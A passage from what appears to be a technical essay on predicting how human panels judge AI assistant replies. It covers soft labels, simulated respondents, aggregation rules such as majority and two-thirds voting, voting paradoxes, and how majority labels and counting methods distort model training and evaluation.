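The broadest test so far comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets of human answers on subjects ranging from moral dilemmas to economic choices and tested 45 models. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / total variation distance of equal shares).

A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 if it does only as well as giving every option the same share. On the daughter's letter alone, Prediction 1 would score 0 and Prediction 2 would score 25. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Letting models reason for longer before answering made no meaningful difference.

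Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Its total variation distance was 0.142, meaning that it put about 14 percent of respondents under the wrong answer. Predicting equal shares for every answer gave a distance of 0.271, so the model removed nearly half of that error. The questions differ too much from SimBench's to measure progress by comparing the results.

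Assistants have particular trouble with questions that divide people. Developers make an assistant by training a base model to predict text, then using instruction tuning and other post-training to make it follow requests. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. Tuning began to lower scores at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. The daughter's letter, at 60 to 40, is well past that point.

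Their explanation is that text prediction penalises a model for missing anything people commonly write, while training on rewards encourages it to concentrate on one highly rewarded answer. However, Hu and colleagues complicated the comparison by reading the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asking the tuned models to write out percentages.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tried two methods on both kinds of model. In one, a model answered many times as if it were a survey respondent, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, it stated the percentages directly. For the open-weight Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the results were:

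| Total variation distance | Pooled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Post-trained version | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares, for comparison | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The post-trained version did worst when it played respondents and best when it stated percentages. In two smaller pairs of models, the post-trained version also did worse than the base version when answers were pooled, but in one pair the base version was slightly better at stating percentages too. Post-training seems to make a model's own answers more uniform without removing its information about how opinion is divided. A builder using an assistant should therefore ask it for percentages. Getting a model's own answers to match the distribution of opinion is a separate problem that falls under distributional pluralism.

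Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a similar advantage for percentages. They gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents, asked for either one answer or a probability for each option, and pooled the results. On the General Social Survey, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined above) was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. The World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, was harder to predict, but probabilities again did much better for every model that could reliably produce them.

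Pooled answers from newer models still don't match the spread of human answers. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) pooled models' predictions of people's choices in economic games, their survey answers and their traits. Claude Opus 5's predictions had only 53 percent of the human standard deviation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had 63 percent. Centaur, an older model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93 percent. The researchers also estimated the Wasserstein distance that would separate two samples of people by chance. Even for the best model on each task, the distance from the human data averaged 4.6 times that amount.

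Training models directly on response shares improves their predictions considerably. Suh and colleagues tested their models on questions about topics missing from the training data. Predicting equal shares for every answer gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the human responses, and resampling the human respondents gave a floor of 0.031. Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 with its best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning, so prompting closed about a quarter of the gap between equal shares and the floor, and fine-tuning closed more than half. A smaller model, Llama 2 7B, improved about as much on groups absent from its training data as on those it had trained on.

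Accurate overall shares can hide large errors within groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. A simulated panel that exaggerated the differences between its two opinion groups this much could get the overall split right and still wrongly predict that a reply would fail a rule requiring consensus in both groups.

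Models that predict survey answers well may not predict judgments of AI replies as well. In SimBench, models were best at predicting stated attitudes and worse at predicting choices in moral dilemmas. On ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that gave every answer an equal share. Before relying on a model's survey scores, a builder should test the model on cases that the actual panel has judged.

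### Two cases with the same split

Suppose cases D and E each split the panel 50 to 50. The same two blocs might oppose each other both times, or the two splits might be unrelated.

| Members who accept | Both replies | Only D | Only E | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two blocs | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Unrelated halves | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The two rows have identical soft labels. If an assistant gives both replies, half the panel finds neither acceptable in the first row, but only a quarter does in the second. In a third possible case, the people who accept D are exactly those who reject E, so everyone gets one acceptable reply.

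The share of annotators who choose each label can also hide a consistent division between groups. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people judged the tweets for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. Half the annotators saw hate speech in such a tweet, so its soft label is 0.5, the same as if two people in one group and one in the other had seen it.

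In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models capture how opinions fit together by comparing simulated and human correlations between answers to different World Values Survey questions. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives, either by prompting a small language model to answer as a member of the group or by using versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from matching communities. The fine-tuned versions better matched the share of people giving each answer, while prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations. Neither method came close to the human pattern. The correlations were between the groups' average answers, so even a close match would not have shown whether the models capture how an individual's opinions fit together.

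### Disagreements and mistakes

A panel may also divide because some members misread the case. Suppose 40 of 100 people reject the daughter's letter, but ten of them thought the assistant had sent it to her father without asking. If those ten had read the case correctly, support might have risen to 70 percent. A model trained on the original soft label would learn to predict the misreading along with the real objections.

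*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating mistakes from valid disagreement. The study used natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one statement makes another true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements, with the option of choosing several labels for a pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

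In one example, a text said newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the statement false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. Two others said the text gave only a minimum price and left the maximum open. The first annotator's label counted as an error because they rejected their own explanation in the second round, even though two colleagues accepted it.

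The annotators identified errors of their own in 37.6 percent of the 500 pairs. Removing those errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. A stricter test, which kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, reduced the average to 1.28. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from mistakes by the annotators' own standards, but some remained under either test. The error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators.

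*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to the same data. Because the annotators judged the items twice, the model can estimate each item's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

This approach is harder to apply to value judgments. An annotator who rejects an earlier explanation about newspaper prices has probably noticed a mistake. A panel member who stops objecting to the daughter's letter after reading other people's reasons may have noticed a misreading or may have been persuaded, and the second round does not show which. The risk with the other test is that it would class a minority's objections as errors if the minority's reasons made no sense to most of the panel.

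The method also takes a lot of time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report about 26 hours per annotator for the first round and 15 for the second, or roughly 20 minutes per pair for the four annotators combined. A builder could use it on a sample of divided cases to estimate how much of the panel's disagreement comes from misreadings. The builder could also ask members what they thought the assistant had done. If ten people mistakenly say it sent the letter, clarifying the case description will improve the soft label more than collecting another hundred verdicts.

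## Predicting the majority or other collective decision

A builder who chooses the outcome target wants to predict what the panel would decide about a case. That decision depends on an aggregation rule as well as on the verdicts. In symbols, the decision on case j is

d(j) = f[v(1, j), v(2, j), …, v(100, j)],

where f is the rule and v(i, j) is member i's verdict. Even a tiny panel has many possible rules. Three members voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and a rule assigns a yes, a no or a tie to each combination. By the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, that makes 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules. Until the builder names one, "the panel's decision" is not a defined target.

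### Five rules and one set of ratings

In the previous section's example, 100 members rated the daughter's letter from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 5 (clearly acceptable). Ten gave it a 1, twenty a 2, ten a 3, forty a 4 and twenty a 5. Suppose a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a vote to accept, and a mean or median must reach 3.5 for the reply to pass.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60 of 100 accept | acceptable |
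| Two-thirds | 60 accept, 67 needed | not acceptable |
| Unanimity | 60 accept, 100 needed | not acceptable |
| Mean | 3.4 | not acceptable |
| Median | 4 | acceptable |

The mean depends on how strongly people object. If the ten harshest members had given a 2 instead of a 1, the mean would have been 3.5 and the reply would have passed, although the same 60 people would have accepted it. The median gives the same decision as a simple majority here, because it can only reach 4 if at least half the members rate the reply 4 or 5. A member who thinks the reply deserves a 2 can also lower the mean by exaggerating and giving it a 1, but the median stays at 4.

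A two-thirds rule needs a default for cases where neither side reaches two-thirds, such as a 60–40 vote to approve the letter. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that a switch toward an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. A two-thirds rule with a default does not treat the options alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be justified, as when a jury presumes innocence. A developer might likewise presume that a reply about weapons is unacceptable unless a large majority approves it.

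Labels made under one decision rule can't replace labels made under another. Cases A and C from the first section have the same majority label, but only C, with 95 yes votes, would pass a two-thirds rule, and a model can't learn from majority labels to tell the two cases apart.

### The margin

The margin is the distance between the panel's support and the threshold at which the decision changes:

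margin(j) = p(j) − t,

where p(j) is the share saying yes and t is the threshold. Under simple majority, t is 1/2, so case A has a margin of 0.10 and case C a margin of 0.45. Under a two-thirds rule, the margin for case A is about −0.07.

Votes of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 produce the same hard label, although their margins above one half are 0.01 and 0.49. The label omits both the number of objectors and how repeatable the decision is. If 51 percent of the public would accept a reply, a new random panel of 100 would produce a majority for it only about 54 percent of the time, whereas practically every panel would do so if 99 percent of the public would accept it.

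The label also doesn't show how bad an error would be. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a platform that fails to flag a comment, which seems worse if 90 percent of raters think the comment breaks the rules than if 60 percent do. The margin measures this difference. A model that contradicts the majority on a 51 to 49 case agrees with 49 people instead of 51, a loss of two percentage points. On a 99 to 1 case, it loses 98 points. Under simple majority, the loss is always twice the margin above 50 percent.

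### The case for predicting only the decision

One argument for predicting the collective decision is that someone has to act on the result. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and its moderators cannot decide which from a 60 to 40 split alone. This argument is strong for moderation but weaker for an assistant, which can ask the daughter a question or offer her two versions of the letter. Even when someone needs a yes or no, the builder can predict the distribution of opinion first and then apply the decision rule.

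The next step in the argument is that a panel's authority lies in its decision. When an appeal court rules by five votes to four, lower courts follow the ruling and are not bound by the four dissents. A developer who has promised to abide by a panel's decisions has a similar reason to care about the result rather than the vote count. However, many developers have made no such promise. In OpenAI's exercise, for example, staff reviewed the proposals and chose which to adopt, so a majority of participants had no authority to decide the outcome.

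The last premise, that using one label per case keeps training data inexpensive, holds only if somebody has already made the decisions, in which case a log of them can be enough. A builder who recruits 100 people to produce a majority label has paid for 100 verdicts and gains almost nothing by discarding the vote count. Together, the premises best support predicting the outcome where an institution makes binding decisions and records the results but not the votes.

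### Votes and rulings at the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court publishes both its rulings and its justices' votes, so researchers can test predictions of each. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) predicted more than 240,000 votes and 28,000 case outcomes from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the legal issue, the court the case came from and each justice's past voting. For each term, they trained it only on earlier terms.

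Even here, the researchers had to define the outcome. They counted a case as "reverse" when more justices voted to reverse the lower court than to affirm it, leaving out recusals and votes that fitted neither category. They predicted the outcome by predicting each justice's vote and checking whether a majority of the predictions favoured reversal.

| | Justices' votes | Case outcomes |
|---|---|---|
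| Random forest | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Most common result in the previous ten terms | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Adding up the predicted votes did not improve accuracy. If all nine justices voted the same way and the model had a 71.9 percent chance of getting each vote right, independently of the others, a majority of its nine predictions would be right about 92 percent of the time. The actual figure of 70.2 percent implies that the model's errors tended to occur in the same cases.

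Such clusters are likely because many of the model's inputs, such as the issue and the lower court's decision, are the same for every justice in a case. If the model is wrong about one justice, it will tend to be wrong about most of them. The justices also often agree. When the Court is unanimous and the model predicts the same vote for all nine justices, its predictions of the votes and the outcome are either all right or all wrong, so vote accuracy and outcome accuracy are identical. They can differ in close cases. A model that predicts "reverse" for every justice in a 5 to 4 reversal gets the outcome right but four votes wrong.

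The baselines also show that a majority rule can make outcomes look easy to predict. Over the 35 most recent terms in the data, 57 percent of votes and 63 percent of outcomes were reversals, so always guessing "reverse" would have scored six points higher on outcomes than on votes. Katz and colleagues improved on the ten-term baseline by 5.7 points on votes but only 2.7 on outcomes.

### Majorities and right answers

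A common reason to trust a majority is that many people are less likely to be wrong than one. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet made this idea precise in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each voter has the same chance p, greater than 1/2, of finding it, and that voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If p is 0.4, the effect reverses, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

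The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer. Whether a summary contains a factual error is such a question, but it is much less clear that a panel judging the daughter's letter has one to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both the existence and the nature of correct moral answers controversial, but points out that the theorem does not require moral realism. A norm constructed by a society could supply the correct answer, provided the norm existed before the vote.

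The independence assumption is a problem even for factual questions, because panel members read the same case description and a misleading sentence can mislead many of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Suppose that 80 percent of case descriptions are clear and each member judges them correctly 70 percent of the time, while 20 percent are misleading and each member judges them correctly only 30 percent of the time. A single member is right in 62 percent of cases. A huge panel is right in 80 percent, and adding members can't raise that figure because the majority is wrong whenever the description is misleading.

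A majoritarian can reply that a panel's decision deserves respect because the procedure is fair, whether or not the answer is correct. May's theorem supports this reply, as does the Rae-Taylor theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If people are equally likely in advance to favour either option, and everyone gains the same amount from being on the winning side, majority rule gives each person the best expected result. It also leaves the fewest people on the losing side, which for the letter means 40 instead of 60. When stakes differ, the theorem no longer supports giving each person one vote. If each of the 40 objectors had twice as much at stake as each supporter, weighting votes by stake would defeat the letter by 80 to 60.

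The fairness reply works for many value-laden cases, but a majority label then records only which side was larger and is not evidence that the larger side was correct. A developer who relies on this reply also has a reason to keep the vote count, because the reply depends on how many people are outvoted.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Developers often need a panel to judge several connected questions, and the majority's answers can be inconsistent even when every member's answers are consistent. Suppose a policy makes a reply unacceptable if and only if it both could contribute to serious harm and contains information that is hard to find elsewhere. Three members apply the policy to one reply.

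| | Could contribute to harm? | Hard to find elsewhere? | Unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each member follows the policy correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the panel votes on each condition and derives the conclusion from the results, the reply is unacceptable. If it votes directly on the conclusion, the reply is acceptable. "Majority rule" therefore does not fully describe the outcome target when a decision has parts. Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox. In the original example, three judges decide whether a defendant had a contractual obligation, whether he broke it, and whether he is therefore liable.

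List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier proof that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent collective judgments on connected questions if it also accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats members equally and settles each question by the same method.

Preferences can produce the same kind of contradiction, as Condorcet also discovered. Suppose that the panel ranks three possible replies to the daughter.

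| Share of panel | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Write the letter | Suggest a talk first | Refuse |
| One third | Suggest a talk first | Refuse | Write the letter |
| One third | Refuse | Write the letter | Suggest a talk first |

Two-thirds of the panel prefer writing the letter to suggesting a talk, two-thirds prefer suggesting a talk to refusing, and two-thirds prefer refusing to writing the letter. Every reply loses to another, so the panel has no favourite. A model that gives each reply a single score cannot reproduce all three majorities, because the score for writing the letter would have to be higher than itself.

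Majoritarians answer that such cycles need an unusual mix of opinions. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large groups, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cycles are impossible when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The three replies could be ordered from least to most interference, with suggesting a talk in the middle, but the last third of the panel prefers both ends to the middle, so its preferences are not single-peaked on that line. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that a comparable restriction on members' judgments removes the doctrinal paradox.

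Discussion may also reduce these problems. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2006) describes deliberative democrats who argue that it does, and polls taken before and after group deliberation are consistent with their view. A simulated panel trained on verdicts that people gave alone would not include this effect.

Given that reply, cycles are a modest worry for panels that judge one reply at a time and a larger one for panels that apply detailed policies, where a single decision may combine several conditions. A builder can test for either problem by having the same members answer all the connected questions. A builder who has only majority labels cannot tell a paradox from a labelling mistake.

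### When few of the people affected are on the panel

Suppose a comment insults a group to which ten of the 100 panel members belong. Nine of those ten find it offensive, as do 36 of the other 90. The panel then decides by 55 votes to 45 that the comment is not offensive, although nine of the ten members it insults disagree.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built an early system to detect such cases. One language model predicted which group a comment targeted. Another predicted how offensive individual raters would find it, using their demographic details and their answers to a short survey about online content. The system combined these predictions to estimate how people in the targeted group would rate the comment. The ratings came from the same dataset used for jury learning.

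The system predicted the average rating among members of the targeted group with an average error of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the raters. As with jury learning, some of that gain was expected because each average covered only a few raters. Identifying the targeted group was difficult, and the system listed exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using such predictions to send comments to human moderators when the targeted group seems to disagree with the majority. They warn against assuming that all members of a group share one opinion, and against using the model instead of recruiting more members of the group.

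A majoritarian can accept the problem and still keep the outcome target. The builder could reserve seats for the affected group, weight votes by stake, or require a majority within the group as well as overall, and all of these rules still produce a single decision. It can also be hard to say who is affected. Elderly parents who depend on their children have a stake in how an assistant handles the daughter's request, but so do adults who have left abusive parents, and the two groups may want opposite replies. If the builder gave one group a veto, that choice would decide the case.

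This argument supports making decisions collectively, but it gives little reason to collect only the results. A developer must know how each group voted to choose among these rules and to notice when one is needed. An archive of majority labels would record the insulting comment as "not offensive" and leave out the nine people who objected.

### Models trained on majority labels

A hard label doesn't show whether the vote was close or lopsided, so a model trained on such labels may become too confident about close cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts in the training set.

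The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and averaged those predictions to get its final answer. The researchers then measured how much probability each model gave to its wrong answers on posts that annotators had split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

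| Trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The model trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes, as the theory predicts. Soft labels reduced that confidence moderately without changing overall accuracy. Predicting annotators separately reduced it much more, though part of that drop probably comes from averaging 106 conflicting predictions, which gives a less extreme result. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so it does not show that any of the models was calibrated.

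Muhumuza and colleagues treat the low accuracy on disputed posts as a failure that none of the training methods could fix, but the labels themselves may explain much of it. Suppose 60 percent of annotators would call a post hate speech and 40 percent would call it offensive. When three random annotators disagree about the post, two of the three will choose "hate speech" 60 percent of the time. Even a model that predicted the exact split and always gave the more popular answer would therefore match the majority label only 60 percent of the time, about as often as the first two models did on disputed posts.

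Careless reading does not seem to explain most of the disagreement. Annotators had highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same. Some of these pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The finding about confidence comes from one dataset and one old, small model, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

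### Scoring a model against the majority

Majority labels can also mislead a builder who uses them only for testing. Resnick and colleagues show that they can rank two models in the wrong order. In their example, 90 percent of raters would say yes to some items, which make up 35 percent of the collection, and 30 percent would say yes to the rest. One very simple model always answers yes and another always answers no. Their chances of agreeing with a randomly chosen rater are

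always yes: 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.51

always no: 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Now suppose the builder scores both models against the majority of three raters. The chance of a yes majority is 0.972 for items with 90 percent support and 0.216 for items with 30 percent support.

always yes: 0.35 × 0.972 + 0.65 × 0.216 = 0.481

always no: 0.35 × 0.028 + 0.65 × 0.784 = 0.519

The order has reversed, and larger panels make the error worse. With a very large panel, the scores approach 0.35 and 0.65. The model that always says yes does well where agreement is strong and badly where it is weaker, but majority scoring ignores how large each majority is. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, which estimates its agreement with the population without this bias.

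They assume that a model is useful to the extent that it agrees with individual people. They recommend this standard when a question has no objective answer, or when it has one but mistakes on obvious cases do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. If an objective answer exists and all mistakes are equally harmful, a builder should score the model against that answer, such as a biopsy result for a model that reads medical scans. If no such answer is available for testing, no panel size guarantees the right ranking.

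When a panel's vote decides the outcome, a model that predicts the vote is useful even if it disagrees with many individual panelists. If five moderators will vote on each comment and the platform will follow the result, the model should be tested with the same voting rule and five voters. When 60 percent of moderators would remove a comment, a random panel of three votes to remove it 65 percent of the time, a panel of five 68 percent and a panel of nine 73 percent, so labels from one size of panel do not describe the decisions of another.

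## Why success on one target does not guarantee success on another

Suppose a model gives each of the 100 panel members a 0.6 probability of accepting the daughter's letter, because it has no information that distinguishes one member from another, and 60 of them do accept it. The best guess for every member is "acceptable", which is right for 60 percent of them. But counting those guesses gives a predicted acceptance share of 100 percent, when the actual share is 60 percent.

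The builder could instead draw each member's verdict at random, with a 0.6 probability of "acceptable". The predicted share is then about 60 percent, which is correct. However, a drawn verdict is right only when it matches the member's real verdict, so accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent.

Averaging the 100 probabilities gives the right share without that loss. The builder can still use "acceptable" as the guess for any particular member.

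| What the builder reports | Individual verdicts right | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's most likely verdict, counted | 60% | 100% |
| A random draw for each member, counted | 52% | about 60% |
| Most likely verdicts for members, average probability for the share | 60% | 60% |

All three rows come from the same model with the same information. The conflict is between ways of reporting a prediction, and a builder can avoid it by storing probabilities.

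Information about individual members reduces the conflict. Suppose the model can tell that 50 members each have a 0.9 probability of accepting the letter and the other 50 each have a 0.3 probability. Predicting each member's most likely verdict is now right 80 percent of the time. Counting those predictions gives an acceptance share of 50 percent, which is 10 points below the expected 60 percent, instead of 40 points above it. Random draws are right 70 percent of the time. If the model could predict every verdict with certainty, all three methods would agree.

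Counting each member's most likely verdict can also predict the wrong majority. Suppose 60 members each have a 0.55 probability of accepting a reply and 40 each have a 0.1 probability. Counting the most likely verdicts gives 60 acceptances and 40 rejections, a majority for acceptance. But the expected number of acceptances is 60 × 0.55 + 40 × 0.1 = 37, so if the members decide independently, a majority will almost certainly reject the reply.

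Averaging the predicted probabilities across a panel gives the correct share only if those probabilities are right for that case. If 90 percent of the panel accepts each letter in one half of a collection and 30 percent accepts each letter in the other half, a model that always gives a probability of 0.6 is calibrated overall, but its predicted share is wrong by 30 points on every letter. So a builder also has to check the predicted share for each case.

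### What each loss function rewards

With more than two possible verdicts, the best single guess depends on how the builder measures error. Suppose the panel rates an assistant's joke about a religious leader from 1 to 5. Forty members give it a 1, five a 2, fifteen a 3, twenty a 4 and twenty a 5, and the model again has no information that distinguishes one member from another.

| Loss | Best prediction for each member | In this case |
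|---|---|---|
| Share of guesses that are wrong | Most common rating (mode) | 1 |
| Absolute error | Middle rating (median) | 3 |
| Squared error | Average rating (mean) | 2.75 |
| Cross-entropy | Whole distribution | 40%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 20% |

Predicting 3 for everybody gives the lowest average distance from the real ratings, although only 15 members chose it. Predicting 1 gives the most exact matches but would suggest that the whole panel found the joke clearly unacceptable. Predicting 2.75 would give no exact matches, because members cannot choose that rating.

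The mode, median and mean can all be calculated from the whole distribution, but none is enough to recover it. If a builder may need both individual guesses and the share of people giving each answer, that is a reason to train with cross-entropy and choose the single guess afterwards.

Yes-or-no verdicts are a partial exception. When yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean is the share of yes verdicts, so minimizing squared error recovers the distribution too.

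### Counting classifications

Quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how common each class is in a collection. One method, "classify and count", is to label every item and count the labels. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a quantification competition, says this method is well known to give poor estimates.

The error has a simple formula, which *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sets out. Let p be the true share of members who accept a reply. Let t be the fraction of those members whom the model labels as accepting, and f the fraction of the other members whom it wrongly labels as accepting. Then

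counted share = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose t is 0.8 and f is 0.3.

| True share | Counted share |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |

When 60 of 100 members accept, the model mislabels 12 of those 60 and 12 of the 40 who don't. The errors cancel, so the predicted share is right even though 24 individual predictions are wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) illustrates the same kind of cancellation. But *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that, for given error rates, counting is unbiased at only one true share. A builder who tested this model only on cases that split 60 to 40 would wrongly conclude that counting works in general.

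If the builder knows the error rates, the formula can be rearranged to correct the count:

p = (counted share − f) / (t − f).

A counted share of 75 percent becomes (0.75 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 90 percent. The correction cannot help in the example that opened this section, where the model labels everyone as accepting, because t and f are both 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that the correction can also produce impossible results. With the error rates above, a counted share of 25 percent would become minus 10 percent.

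The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same on new cases. That is doubtful for a simulated panel, which might identify objectors well when a reply concerns religion and badly when it concerns family duties.

Averaging probabilities, which this literature calls "probabilistic classify and count", avoids the loss of information but can still give wrong results when the cases change. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) identifies such changes as the main reason simple counting fails. A model trained on replies that most people accepted may give probabilities of acceptance that are too high for a batch of more controversial replies.

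One response is to predict shares directly. *LeQua@CLEF2022* cites Vapnik's principle, a machine learning rule of thumb against solving a harder problem as a step toward an easier one. By that reasoning, a builder who needs only the share should not predict 100 individual verdicts first.

### Filling in missing verdicts

Statisticians face a similar choice when they impute missing values, which means filling them in so that a dataset can be analysed as if it were complete. *Imputation is not prediction*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, compares ways of doing this in a simulation. Regression imputation, which fills each gap with a best guess, came closer to the true values than the alternative, but it biased the estimate that the analysis was meant to produce and made it look too precise. Van Buuren warns that choosing a method by how well it recreates the missing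 data can increase the number of false findings.

Best guesses cause this problem because they vary less than real values. Suppose that members' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and that a model explains a quarter of their variance. The guesses that minimize squared error then have a standard deviation of √0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6, half the real spread. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of √0.75 × 1.2, or about 1.04. Adding random noise of that size to each guess restores the full spread but raises the typical error from 1.04 to 1.47 points.

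Under-dispersion is therefore not always a sign of bad individual predictions. If each digital twin gives the best guess for its person, the twins' answers should vary less than people's answers do, so it is a mistake to treat those guesses as a sample of the public.

In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how every annotator would have labelled every text in six datasets. The datasets contain judgments about text on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and social norms, and in most of them only a few of the available annotators labelled each text. One model, based on product-recommendation methods, reduced the variance of the labels in all six datasets. In one example, it put 75 percent of people in the middle category, far more than in the original data.

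Training another model on the filled-in data usually made its predictions worse. On the politeness dataset, the score for predicting the majority label fell from 0.38 with the original data to 0.22 with data from the recommendation model, though on the other datasets this score changed little or not at all. The predicted labels were more useful as examples in a prompt. When ChatGPT predicted the labels of people who had labelled very few texts, prompts containing only predicted labels produced better predictions than prompts containing only real ones on five of the six datasets. These tests covered only 30 people per dataset, and the methods are now old, but the results fit the distinction between guessing a person's verdict and reproducing the spread of opinion.

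### Better distributions, worse individual answers

Fine-tuning can move the two kinds of accuracy in opposite directions. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. They used 170 of the experiments to train a model to produce each participant's answer from the participant's demographic details, the text the participant had read, and the question. They tested it on the other 40.

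They scored individual answers by their distance from the real ones, as in the digital-twin research described earlier, and compared distributions using Wasserstein distance on scales from 0 to 1. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, were:

| | Individual accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
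| Fine-tuned on contrasting answers | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, the model predicted individuals' answers much better than a baseline of evenly spread answers did, but its distribution was no closer to the human one than the baseline was. Ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers reduced the distance between the model's distribution and the human one by 26 percent but lowered individual accuracy by 3.4 points. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

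The version in the third row learned from pairs of participants who had answered the same question differently. Training pushed the model to choose a participant's own answer over the other person's. This version had the best individual accuracy but a smaller improvement in the distribution.

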